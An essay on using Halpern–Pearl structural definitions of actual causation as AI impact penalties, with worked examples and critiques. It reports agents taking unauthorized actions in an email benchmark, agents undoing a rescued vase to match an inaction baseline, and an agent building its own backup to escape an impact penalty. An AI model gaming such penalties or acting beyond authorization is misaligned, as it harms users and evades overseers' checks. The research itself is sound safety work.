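# Structural-equation definitions of actual causation as candidate impact measures

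## Impact penalties, structural equations and the problem of backup causes

An impact measure is a number that represents how much an AI agent has changed the world around it. A designer can subtract this number from the agent's reward, which gives the agent a reason to finish its task while disturbing little else. The number depends on a rule for which changes count as caused by the agent. Identifying which particular events caused a particular outcome is an old problem, which philosophers and computer scientists call the problem of actual causation. The best-known formal definitions come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published one in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern alone modified it again in 2015. These definitions matter for impact measures mainly in cases where an agent does damage that something else would have done anyway.

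### What an impact penalty is for

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because a reward function is in effect indifferent to anything it leaves out. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm. The paper therefore suggests penalizing change in general, on the grounds that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them and a random disruption is more likely to hurt than help.

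Current agents do cause this sort of trouble. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks and ran 11 language models on it. The models made changes that the user had not authorized, such as replying to the wrong email, in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. The benchmark scores each run against a written list of permitted changes, whereas an impact penalty is for situations where nobody has written such a list.

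Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. At each time step t the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the resulting state. The deviation measure d compares s_{t+1} with a *baseline* state s′_{t+1}, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a sensible β, the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the few seconds an agent saves by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs does not outweigh the large reward for making an omelette.

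The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It fails when things other than the agent are also changing the world. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt because the person eating it would count as an irreversible change. The *inaction baseline* avoids this by using the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had proposed a similar baseline, the world in which the AI is never switched on. To give this world a nonzero probability, they imagined sending the switch-on signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. A later variant, the *stepwise* inaction baseline, uses the state that would have resulted if the agent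 had skipped only its latest action.

The choice of deviation measure d also matters. If d measures only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both receive the maximum penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged, over all states, how much harder each had become to reach. A related measure, attainable utility, measures the change in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

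These proposals and the survey of their problems by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, are no longer recent, but the comparison with inaction is still used. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it in a literature summary as the usual approach to side effects. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a penalty of this type as one of five terms in the utility function of an agent that accepts correction. The "inaction" in this penalty is purely symbolic and leaves the world as it is. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers score each action a language model proposes and penalize the action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious alternative, such as deferring or doing nothing.

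Some evidence suggests that penalties change what language-model agents do. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant each other favors that sometimes damaged an absent team's work. A penalty on that damage cut the harmful share from 43.9% to 24.1% in the scenarios built as traps, though the agents also granted fewer favors overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%). But the penalty targeted a harm the experimenters had already named, so the result provides little evidence about a general impact measure.

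### The causal claim inside the baseline

Amodei and colleagues wanted a comparison with a passive policy to leave "only changes attributable to the agent's intervention". Attributing a change to an agent is a causal judgment, which the comparison only approximates. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) acknowledged this in *SafeLife 1.0*, which presents a test environment for side effects. They said a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, which were beyond their scope, so they used an inaction baseline instead.

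An impact penalty penalizes an agent for particular episodes, so it needs causal statements about single events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this *actual* causality and gives the example that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. He separates it from *type* causality, which covers general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer." General knowledge helps an agent predict, but it does not establish what happened on a given occasion. *Type and Token Causality*, an online introduction, gives the example of an agent pushing a block in a room with obstacles. Every obstacle can affect the block's path, but only the nearby ones do on any one push.

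In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl use a *structural causal model* to combine general causal knowledge with the facts of a particular case. The general knowledge is in the equations, each of which states how one variable's value depends on other variables. Some background variables have no equation, because factors outside the model determine them. A choice of values for these variables is called a *context*, and it supplies the facts of the case. Halpern and Pearl mostly consider models without feedback, where the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. Given a context, solving the equations in that order yields exactly one course of events.

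An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with that value and leaving every other equation unchanged. The equals sign therefore works like an assignment in a computer program. If the equation for X is X = Y + 1, then setting Y to 4 makes X equal 5, but setting X to 5 doesn't change Y.

### A robot, a ball and a vase

Suppose a robot's arm swings towards a vase while a child's ball is already in flight towards it. The arm gets there first and smashes the vase, and the ball passes through the space where the vase had been. Five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, describe the episode: R (the robot swings its arm), C (the child's ball is in flight), RH (the arm hits the vase), CH (the ball hits an intact vase) and V (the vase breaks). The context sets R = 1 and C = 1, and the other three follow from these equations:

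- RH = R
- CH = C and not RH
- V = RH or CH

This example adapts a standard one from the causation literature, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. Halpern's equations for the bottle are the same as these, with Suzy's throw in place of the arm and Billy's in place of the ball. The words "and not RH" express the assumption that the arm is quicker. Halpern notes that the context could instead determine which arrives first, and that the analysis would not change.

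The simplest test for causation is the *but-for* test, which courts use. By this test, the swing caused the vase to break if the vase would not have broken but for the swing. Formally, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and setting X to some other value x′, with nothing else held fixed, makes the outcome false. Setting R and C to each combination of values gives the following.

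| Setting | RH | CH | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, C = 1 (what happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R = 0, C = 1 (arm stays still) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R = 1, C = 0 (no ball) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R = 0, C = 0 (neither) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If R = 0, the arm misses, the ball hits and V is still 1, so the swing is not a but-for cause of the breakage. Neither is the ball, since V is also 1 when C = 0. By this test, neither the arm nor the ball broke the vase, although anyone watching would have named the arm. In this pattern, called *preemption*, one event brings about an outcome and thereby stops a backup that would also have brought it about.

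The inaction baseline has the same problem, because asking what would have happened if the agent had done nothing is asking the but-for question with R = 0. If the penalty compares the final states by whether the vase is broken, the deviation is zero and the robot receives no penalty.

A penalty applied at every step does slightly better. Between the arm's arrival and the ball's, the vase is broken in reality but whole in the baseline, so the robot is penalized for the difference. That penalty can be very small. Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise version compares two imagined futures and discounts later steps by a factor γ per step. If the arm beats the ball by n steps, the vase differs between the two futures only during the first n steps, which make up 1 − γⁿ of the total weight. With γ = 0.99 and a lead of three steps, that is about 3%.

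Now suppose the robot catches the ball instead. The vase survives, whereas under inaction it would have broken, so a measure that penalizes every change from inaction penalizes the rescue, even though it did not penalize the smash. Krakovna and colleagues saw a consequence of this in experiments that rewarded agents for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. Agents with an inaction baseline earned the reward and then put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have without them.

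One could reply that zero is the correct penalty for the smash, because the vase would have been broken anyway and the household is no worse off. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes the same division in work on harm. On counterfactual accounts, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it, and on causal accounts, it harms them if it caused the harm. The counterfactual answer seems defensible for a single vase and a ball that was certain to hit it.

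Exempting an agent from the penalty because a backup would have done the same thing is harder to defend when the backup is another agent. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Low impact* describes two highly capable AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each reasons that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same work, so each counts its own impact as close to zero even though together they transform the world. The entry credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and adds that an agent might build its own backup in one round to qualify for the exemption in the next. In that case, the penalty itself gives the agent a reason to create the backup.

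The same worry arises in designs for investigating failures in systems of many AI agents. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for keeping forensic records of such systems, measures an agent's effect by replaying the record without that agent, leaving the others free to compensate, and checking how much less likely the harm becomes. Someone can push each agent's measured effect towards zero by spreading an act across redundant agents. *HANSARD* therefore defines a second effect, measured with chosen events held at their recorded values during the replay. The Halpern–Pearl definitions use a similar idea, and under all three, Suzy's throw, and so the arm, is the cause.

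### What a definition must supply

Getting the vase right is only a start. To serve as an impact measure, a definition of actual causation has to supply four things.

A definition of actual causation has to determine whether any action the model can express caused any outcome it can express, and its verdicts have to be ones that people would accept. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the "right" one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. In practice, that means testing definitions on many examples.

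A definition of actual causation used as an impact measure also has to yield a number, because the penalized reward trades impact against task reward. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, or a robot that broke a vase alone from one that was a minor contributor.

The agent also needs a procedure it can run. Even the inaction baseline can take a lot of computation. In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley computed it by running a copy of the starting state forward without the agent. Because some of the environments are random or chaotic, they sampled 1,000 states from that run and another 1,000 from the agent's own. They thought this made most sense at the end of an episode. If the agent must also search for the right variables to hold fixed, it may need to simulate many counterfactual worlds instead of one. Halpern and Pearl also describe their notion as retrospective,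 meant for cases where all the relevant facts are known, whereas an agent choosing an action has to predict the context first and then work out what its action would cause in it.

Last, the answer should not depend on arbitrary modeling choices. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that an event can be a cause in one model and not in another closely related one. They regard this as a strength because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better, as happens in court. An agent computing a penalty thousands of times has no such process for choosing between models. Older impact measures had a similar problem. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the choice of representation could decide whether a spinning fan counts as an unchanging environment or a constantly changing one.

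Suppose we delete RH and CH from the vase model and write a single equation, V = R or C. This smaller model predicts the same V as the larger one for every setting of R and C, so no experiment that records only those three variables can distinguish the two models. But the arm and the ball play identical roles in the smaller model, so a definition that uses only the equations and the context must count both as causes or neither.

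## The three Halpern–Pearl definitions, tested on standard examples

All three Halpern–Pearl definitions apply the but-for test while holding some variables fixed. They differ in which variables may be held fixed and at what values, and these differences change what counts as a cause in several well-known cases.

### Dependence under a contingency

The philosopher David Lewis had already tried to repair the but-for test by applying it link by link. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) restates his idea for structural models, so that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain is a but-for cause of the next. This works when the backup never gets started. Suppose Billy will throw his rock only if Suzy doesn't throw hers. Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of her rock's flight. The flight is a but-for cause of the broken window, because if her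 rock vanished in mid-air, Suzy would still have thrown it, so Billy wouldn't throw his and the window wouldn't break.

In the vase case, no chain of but-for causes links the swing to the vase breaking. The swing is a but-for cause of the arm hitting the vase (RH = 1), but setting RH to 0 lets the ball through, so CH becomes 1 and the vase breaks anyway. Lewis's rule also implies causation in cases where most people see none. In another of Hitchcock's examples, Suzy throws a rock at a window, Billy leaps up and blocks it, and the window survives. The throw is a but-for cause of the block, and the block is a but-for cause of the window's survival, so under Lewis's rule Suzy's throw is a cause of the window's survival.

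Halpern and Pearl instead consider whether the outcome would depend on the event under some *contingency*, such as the child never having thrown the ball, even if it did not depend on the event as things stood. If every contingency were allowed, the ball would be a cause too, since the breakage depends on the ball when the arm stays still. They therefore wanted to allow only contingencies that "do not interfere with active causal processes." The three definitions are successive attempts to state that restriction formally.

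### The conditions in symbols

Let M be a structural causal model and u a context. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that the statement φ is true in M in that context. Square brackets mark interventions, so (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] φ means that φ would be true if someone set X to x′. X can stand for several variables at once, such as the swing and the ball's flight together. X = x is an *actual cause* of φ in (M, u) when three conditions hold:

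- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** φ depends on X = x, in a sense that differs between the three versions.
- **AC3:** No smaller set of the variables in X satisfies AC1 and AC2. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

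In the 2001 version, AC2 requires a way of splitting the model's variables (leaving out the background ones) into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. Roughly, the variables in Z carry the influence from the cause to the outcome, and those in W are off to the side. There must be some values w for W and some alternative value x′ for X such that:

- **AC2(a):** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ. With W held at w, changing the cause removes the outcome.
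- **AC2(b):** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← actual] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z. With W still at w, restoring the cause restores the outcome, even after resetting any of the variables in Z to the values they actually had.

The first part is the but-for test under a contingency, where w can differ from the actual values. The second part is meant to exclude causes like the ball.

The 2005 version keeps AC2(a) and makes AC2(b) harder to satisfy:

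- **AC2(b), 2005:** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← actual] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

The outcome must now also hold when only some of the contingency comes about and the rest of W follows its own equations.

In 2015 Halpern dropped AC2(b) and restricted AC2(a) instead:

- **AC2, 2015:** for some set of variables W and some alternative value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← actual] not-φ.

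A contingency can now hold variables only at their actual values. AC2(b) is no longer needed, because restoring X while the variables in W keep their actual values reproduces what happened. Halpern was motivated by how people argue about such cases. To show that Suzy and not Billy shattered the bottle, we point out that her rock hit it and his didn't.

In every version, a combination of W, its values and x′ that satisfies AC2 is called a *witness*. If W is empty, the test reduces to the but-for test, and Halpern proves that any single event that is a but-for cause is also a cause under all three definitions. An impact measure that replaces the but-for test with one of these definitions can therefore attribute more changes to the agent, but it can't remove any.

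### The vase, step by step

In the vase case, R = 1, C = 1, RH = 1, CH = 0 and V = 1. To show that the swing is a cause under the 2001 definition, we put C in W and set it to 0, so that there is no ball.

1. With C = 0 and R = 0, neither the arm nor the ball hits, and V = 0. AC2(a) holds.
2. With C = 0 and R = 1, the arm hits and V = 1. RH and CH already have their actual values, so resetting them changes nothing. AC2(b) holds.
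3. The 2005 version adds one check, in which C keeps its actual value of 1. This is just what happened, and V = 1.

The same reasoning fails for the ball. If we put R in W and set it to 0, the vase survives when C = 0, so AC2(a) holds. When C = 1, the ball hits the vase and breaks it. But AC2(b) requires the vase to break even after we reset CH to its actual value of 0. With the arm still and CH = 0, nothing hits the vase, so V = 0 and AC2(b) fails.

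No other choice of W works. If W includes CH, the ball cannot affect the vase. If W excludes CH, AC2(a) can hold only if the arm misses, and resetting CH to 0 then again leaves the vase intact.

The 2015 definition doesn't allow setting C to 0 when testing the swing, because the ball was in flight. Instead, the test freezes CH at its actual value of 0 and sets R to 0. The arm misses, the ball doesn't hit either, and V = 0, so the swing is a cause. The ball alone isn't a cause, because if C is set to 0, the arm still hits and V stays at 1, whichever other variables are frozen at their actual values. The ball isn't part of a larger cause either. Any set of earlier changes that saves the vase must change R or RH, and with CH frozen at 0, changing either one alone is enough.

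The 2015 definition needs the world with R = 0, C = 1 and CH = 0 to show that the arm is a cause, and the earlier definitions need the same world to show that the ball isn't. In this world, the ball flies towards an unprotected vase but doesn't hit it, which the equation for CH rules out. An agent can reach any of these verdicts only if it can override CH in its world model without changing anything that CH depends on. An inaction baseline doesn't require this, because the agent only has to predict what would happen if it did nothing.

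### A loaded gun that nobody fires

The 2005 change was a response to a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl (2003). A prisoner dies if person A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. The equation for the death is

D = (A and B) or C

A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, C does, and the victim dies (A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, D = 1). C's shot is a but-for cause of the death. A loaded a gun that nobody fired, and Halpern assumes we would not want to call this a cause.

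Under the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the prisoner's death. If we put B and C in W and set B to 1 and C to 0, then B shoots and C doesn't. The prisoner then dies if A loaded the gun and lives if A didn't, which satisfies both parts of AC2.

The 2005 definition also requires the death to occur when we impose only part of that contingency. If we set C to 0 and leave B alone, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so the condition fails. No other witness works, because A's loading makes a difference only when B shoots and C doesn't. The 2015 definition gives the same answer more directly. C shot, and unless we change that, the prisoner dies whatever A does.

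An impact measure based on the 2001 definition would make the corresponding mistake. Suppose a robot leaves a bottle of solvent uncapped, nobody brings a flame near it, and the house burns down because of faulty wiring. The fire depends on the open bottle in the contingency where the wiring is sound and someone lights a match beside the bottle, so the measure would penalize the robot for the fire.

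Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, showed that one could have changed the model instead of the definition. If we add a variable E for B firing the gun that A loaded, with E = A and B, and let D = E or C, then A's loading is not a cause even under the 2001 definition, because resetting E to its actual value of 0 makes AC2(b) fail. Halpern proved that whenever X = x is a cause under the 2001 definition but not under the 2005 one, we can add variables, while preserving all the relations among the old ones, so that X = x is no longer a cause under the 2001 definition.

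This theorem is less helpful to a machine than to a person. In the worst case, the construction needs a new variable for every witness, and Halpern concedes that the new variables can be unnatural. He writes that it is unclear how to automate the analysis without a principled way of choosing them. He cites work by Beer and colleagues on tracing software errors, where the program's specification determines the variables and some examples need the 2005 condition.

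### A lamp with three-position switches

The philosopher Brad Weslake devised a case that the 2005 change does not fix. A lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on when at least two switches are in the same position. Suppose A = 1, B = −1 and C = −1. The lamp is on because B and C match. A matches neither, so it seems irrelevant.

It is nevertheless a cause under both earlier definitions. If B is set to 1 and C stays at −1, the lamp is on when A is at 1, because A matches B, and off when A is at 0, because all three positions differ. The extra check in the 2005 version doesn't change this result, because leaving B alone gives the actual scene, where the lamp is on.

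Under the 2015 definition, we can't move B to 1. B and C still match, so the lamp stays on whatever position A is in, and A is not a cause. B and C are each still but-for causes, since moving either to 0 would turn the lamp off.

The earlier definitions also give strange results for elections, as Jonathan Livengood pointed out. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. The votes for B are not causes of A's victory. Now add a candidate C who receives no votes. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each vote for B becomes a cause of A's victory. The witness is a contingency in which eight of A's supporters switch to C, leaving A ahead of C by 9 to 8. If one of B's voters then also switched to C, A would only tie. Under the 2015 definition, any eight of A's voters together form a cause, and B's voters are not part of any cause. A penalty based on the earlier definitions could therefore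 wrongly penalize an agent for an outcome it had worked against.

However, the lamp is weaker evidence for the 2015 definition than it first appears. Halpern also describes it as being on when at least one of the three positions has no switch in it. With three switches and three positions, this gives the same equation. But on this description, the lamp is on because no switch is at 0, and A's being at 1 is part of the reason. If A moved to 0, the lamp would still be on, but because no switch was at 1. It therefore seems reasonable, on this description, to call A a cause.

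A is a cause under all three definitions if we add variables recording which position is empty, but under none of them if the added variables instead record which position has two switches. In the original model, A is not a cause under the 2015 definition, whichever story is true.

In another voting example, from a 2010 paper by Clark Glymour and co-authors, no version matches Halpern's intuition. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first person, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise, the majority wins. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote to stay, so they all go.

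Under the earlier definitions, all five votes are causes of the round-up, including the three against it. Under the 2015 definition, only the first person's vote is a cause. The second person's vote is not, because if that person had switched, the first would have stood alone against the other four and still won. Halpern thinks the first two votes are the causes, but he has to add variables for which rule was in force to get that answer.

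### Two sufficient sources of a fire

Lightning strikes a dry forest at the same time as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Let L stand for the lightning, MD for the dropped match and FF for the forest fire:

FF = L or MD

Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the lightning and the match are each causes, because if we set either one to 0, the fire depends on the other. Under the 2015 definition, neither is a cause alone. The match was dropped, so we can't remove it when testing the lightning, and the fire happens with or without the lightning. But changing both prevents the fire, so the cause is the pair L = 1 and MD = 1. Halpern calls each event *part of a cause*.

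If the fire had needed both (FF = L and MD), each would be a but-for cause and so a cause under all three definitions. Unlike the earlier definitions, the 2015 definition therefore distinguishes a fire with two sufficient sources from a fire with two necessary ones.

The smaller vase model, V = R or C, has the same structure as the first fire example, so the swing and the ball are each a cause under the earlier definitions and each part of a cause under the 2015 definition.

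Halpern says that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the 2015 definition. Hitchcock reports that when two rocks hit a window at once, most people judge both throws to be causes of the breakage. An impact measure should probably follow ordinary usage here. If it penalized only complete causes, two robots that smashed the same vase simultaneously, each with enough force to break it alone, would both avoid a penalty.

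Halpern proves that if X = x is part of a cause under the 2015 definition, it is a cause under both earlier definitions. Suppose the 2015 cause consists of several events, X₁ to Xₙ, with some other variables frozen at their actual values. To show that X₁ alone is a cause under the 2001 definition, the changes to X₂ through Xₙ are treated as part of the contingency. Changing X₁ as well removes the outcome, which satisfies AC2(a). Restoring X₁ to its actual value must bring the outcome back, because otherwise the changes to X₂ through Xₙ would have been enough to remove the outcome without X₁, and AC3 would have excluded X₁ from the cause. The same argument covers the resets in AC2(b) and the partial contingencies in the 2005 version.

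The converse is false, as switch A in the lamp case shows. If we count parts of causes, replacing the 2005 definition with the 2015 one can therefore shorten the list of events attributed to an agent but never lengthen it.

### When the verdict depends on options nobody took

All three definitions have a further problem with side effects that vary in amount, as many do. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, the case is like the fire with two sufficient sources. If it takes 80, only A's pollution was enough by itself.

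In this last case, only A is a cause under the 2015 definition. Under the earlier definitions, whether B is also a cause depends on how much A could have dumped. B is not a cause if A's only options were 0 and 100 kilograms, but it is if A could also have dumped 50, because in that contingency the fish die with B's 60 kilograms and survive without them.

The 2015 definition has a similar weakness. In an example from Dyrkolbotn's *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a lethal dose, saving Bob requires changing what both of them did, so Jane is part of the cause. If Julie could also have given nothing, changing her action alone is enough to save Bob, so AC3 removes Jane from the cause. Jane's status therefore depends on an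 option that Julie never took, and Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why it should.

Oddly, Jane can also be a cause when she gives a small dose but not when she gives a large one. If she gives 1% of a lethal dose and Julie gives the other 99%, Jane is a but-for cause. If Jane gives 99% and Julie gives 100%, and Julie could have given nothing, Jane is not even part of a cause.

An agent's penalty could therefore depend on which alternative actions its world model lists for everyone else. Two models could make the same predictions about everything people actually do but list different alternatives.

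### What verdicts on examples can establish

Halpern admits that good verdicts on test cases can't prove a definition right. People may revise a definition because of a single bad verdict, as with the loaded gun.

The 2010 paper by Glymour and co-authors that introduced the ranch example also criticized judging definitions by examples. Dyrkolbotn quotes its description of this method as "induction from intuitions about an infinitesimal fraction of the possible examples and counterexamples." An outcome that depends on just five yes-or-no votes has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible voting rules, and the literature discusses a handful. The paper proposed looking for reliable indicators of actual causation rather than a sweeping definition.

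*What caused what?* (2017) reports a related criticism from Weslake, that the rules about contingencies can be refined to handle more and more test cases, but the resulting rules have no principled justification beyond their success on those cases.

The history of the field makes this worry hard to dismiss. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) refers to dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposals and counterexamples, reviews four versions of AC2, and argues that none of them should be *the* definition of actual causation.

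Even so, researchers still use the Halpern–Pearl definitions. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) presents all three versions for fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) calls the Halpern–Pearl definition perhaps the most prominent current one and extends it to settings without structural equations.

Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of that name, distinguish two kinds of test case. When a machine of known design fails, there is a fact about which components were faulty and which replacements would fix it. In legal and everyday cases, judgments vary with the description and get mixed up with moral views. They don't expect a theory to satisfy everyone about legal and everyday cases, but they expect it not to violate our most basic judgments about responsibility.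 They call the plain 2015 definition clean and agree that it gets the rock-throwing case right, but they offer another case where they think it fails badly.

A gang leader orders a henchman to join in a murder, and the henchman always obeys. Both shoot, and either shot would have killed the victim. Let GS and HS stand for the leader and the henchman shooting, and ED for the victim's death:

- HS = GS
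- ED = GS or HS

If the leader doesn't shoot, neither does the henchman, and the victim lives, so the leader's shot is a but-for cause. If only the henchman doesn't shoot, the victim still dies. Changing both shots would save the victim, but changing the leader's is enough, so AC3 rules out the pair, and the henchman's shot is not part of the cause under the 2015 definition.

Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable." Supposing that the henchman obeys only with some probability doesn't help, because under Halpern's treatment of chance the probability that the henchman is a cause is still zero.

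They accept the same verdict when the structure describes a machine. If one component is stuck at 1 and forces a second to 1, and a 1 from either is enough to produce the bad output, the repair is to replace the first component. They report that Halpern, in personal communication, endorsed the verdict on this structure.

Both earlier definitions, which the review leaves aside, do better here. They count the henchman as a cause because, if we set GS to 0 as a contingency, whether the victim dies depends on what the henchman does. The 2015 definition's result also depends on the leader firing. If the leader only gives the order and two henchmen shoot, the two shots together are a cause and each henchman is part of it.

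This seems to me a serious problem for using the 2015 definition in an impact measure. An AI agent that joins in any damage its operator is already doing is in the same position as the henchman, so it would receive no penalty.

One of several replies from defenders of the method is to claim less for it. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* accepts that intuitions about the examples vary and asks only whether a new definition does better than the Halpern–Pearl ones. To keep the comparison fair, it uses Halpern and Pearl's own examples and relies almost entirely on their intuitions. Such a comparison can show that one definition beats another on a shared set of cases, but not that either would do well on the cases an agent meets.

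Dyrkolbotn agrees with much of the 2010 criticism but thinks the remedy is to state general principles that any definition should satisfy. His "principle of presumption" is that we may regard a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. In the poison case, the mere fact that Julie could have given nothing is not evidence that Jane's half dose was preempted. He argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition both violate the principle. Such a principle covers many cases, including ones nobody has thought of, but people still have to be persuaded to accept it.

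Halpern argues that many of the counterexamples are objections to the model rather than the definition. He goes through five from the literature and, for each, tells a second story that fits the same model but prompts different intuitions, as with the lamp. If the two stories call for different verdicts, the model must be leaving out something that distinguishes them. This is a good reply when a person is applying the definition, because a person can notice a silly verdict and add a variable. But for an impact measure, the verdicts a definition gives before anyone repairs the model matter most.

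Adding variables also makes the verdicts unstable, as Halpern proved. Suppose A = 1 and B = 1 are unrelated events, so A is not a cause of B. We then add a variable X that is normally 1, and B becomes 0 only if A and X are both 0. While X is 1, A and B are related exactly as before. But A = 1 is now a cause of B = 1 under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, with X = 0 as the contingency. Under the 2015 definition, A is part of a cause, together with X. Another variable can cancel the effect of X, so that A is no longer a cause, and adding more variables in this way can keep the verdict alternating forever.

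The alternation depends on new variables taking abnormal values. Halpern shows that under suitable assumptions about which worlds are more normal, an added variable can turn a cause into a non-cause but can't turn it back. The agent would then need a ranking of possible worlds by normality as well as its causal model.

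## Default states and normality, tested on cases the definitions get wrong

A definition of actual causation that uses only the equations and the context must give the same result for any two cases whose equations match. Two antidote stories from Hitchcock (2007) show why this is a problem.

In the first story, an assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Let P stand for poison in the coffee, A for antidote and S for survival:

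S = A or not P

Here there is no poison (P = 0), the bodyguard gives the antidote (A = 1) and the victim survives (S = 1). Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions it did, because survival would have depended on the antidote if there had been poison. Under the 2015 definition the antidote is not a cause by itself, but it and the absence of poison are together a cause. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, though he grants that intuitions may differ. An impact measure that counts parts of causes would still attribute the survival to the bodyguard.

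In the second story, the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good:

- P = A
- S = A or not P

All three variables are now 1. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, so the antidote is not a but-for cause of survival. But if we hold P at its actual value of 1 and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so all three definitions count the antidote as a cause. Most people disagree, because the antidote only removed a danger that would not have existed without it.

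An agent that takes precautions is in the same position as this bodyguard. Suppose a robot lays a sheet over the carpet and then paints the ceiling, which it would not have painted without the sheet. Under all three definitions, laying the sheet is a cause of the carpet being clean. A measure that penalized every outcome the robot caused would therefore penalize the robot for the clean carpet, even though the carpet has not changed.

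### Cases with matching equations

The first antidote case has the same equation as the forest fire with two sufficient sources. The absence of poison corresponds to the lightning, the antidote to the match, and survival to the fire. Yet most people would call the match a cause but not the antidote. In 2007, the philosopher Ned Hall used pairs like this to argue that actual causation must depend on more than the equations.

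The second antidote case matches the vase case if we take the ball's flight as given and drop the variable RH, so that CH = not R and V = R or CH.

| | Vase | Second antidote case |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate cause | R = 1: the arm swings | A = 1: the antidote goes in |
| Its side effect | CH = 0: the ball doesn't hit | P = 1: the poison goes in |
| Outcome | V = 1: the vase breaks | S = 1: the victim survives |
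| Without the candidate cause | The ball hits and the vase breaks | No poison goes in and the victim survives |
| Witness | No swing, the ball still doesn't hit, the vase survives | No antidote, the poison still goes in, the victim dies |

So if a definition uses only these equations and counts the swing as a cause of the breakage, it must also count the antidote as a cause of the survival.

### Default and deviant states

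Hall's remedy was to distinguish a variable's *default* state, the one it is in when nothing acts on it, from its *deviant* states. On his test, something is a cause if the outcome depends on it in any simplified version of the situation, where some deviant values have been returned to their defaults. In the first antidote case, the coffee has no poison, which is its default state, so no simplified version adds poison and the victim's survival never depends on the antidote. In the vase case, the ball in flight is a deviation, so we can remove it, and without it the breakage depends on the swing.

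Hitchcock used defaults to decide when the but-for test is enough. He calls the network of variables linking the candidate cause to the outcome *self-contained* if it never leaves its default states unless the cause makes it do so. In the second antidote case, if no antidote goes in, then no poison goes in and the victim stays alive, all of which are defaults. The network is therefore self-contained, so the but-for test applies, and the antidote is not a cause. In the vase case, the ball hits if the arm stays still. Something outside the network makes it leave its default state, so the but-for test is not enough.

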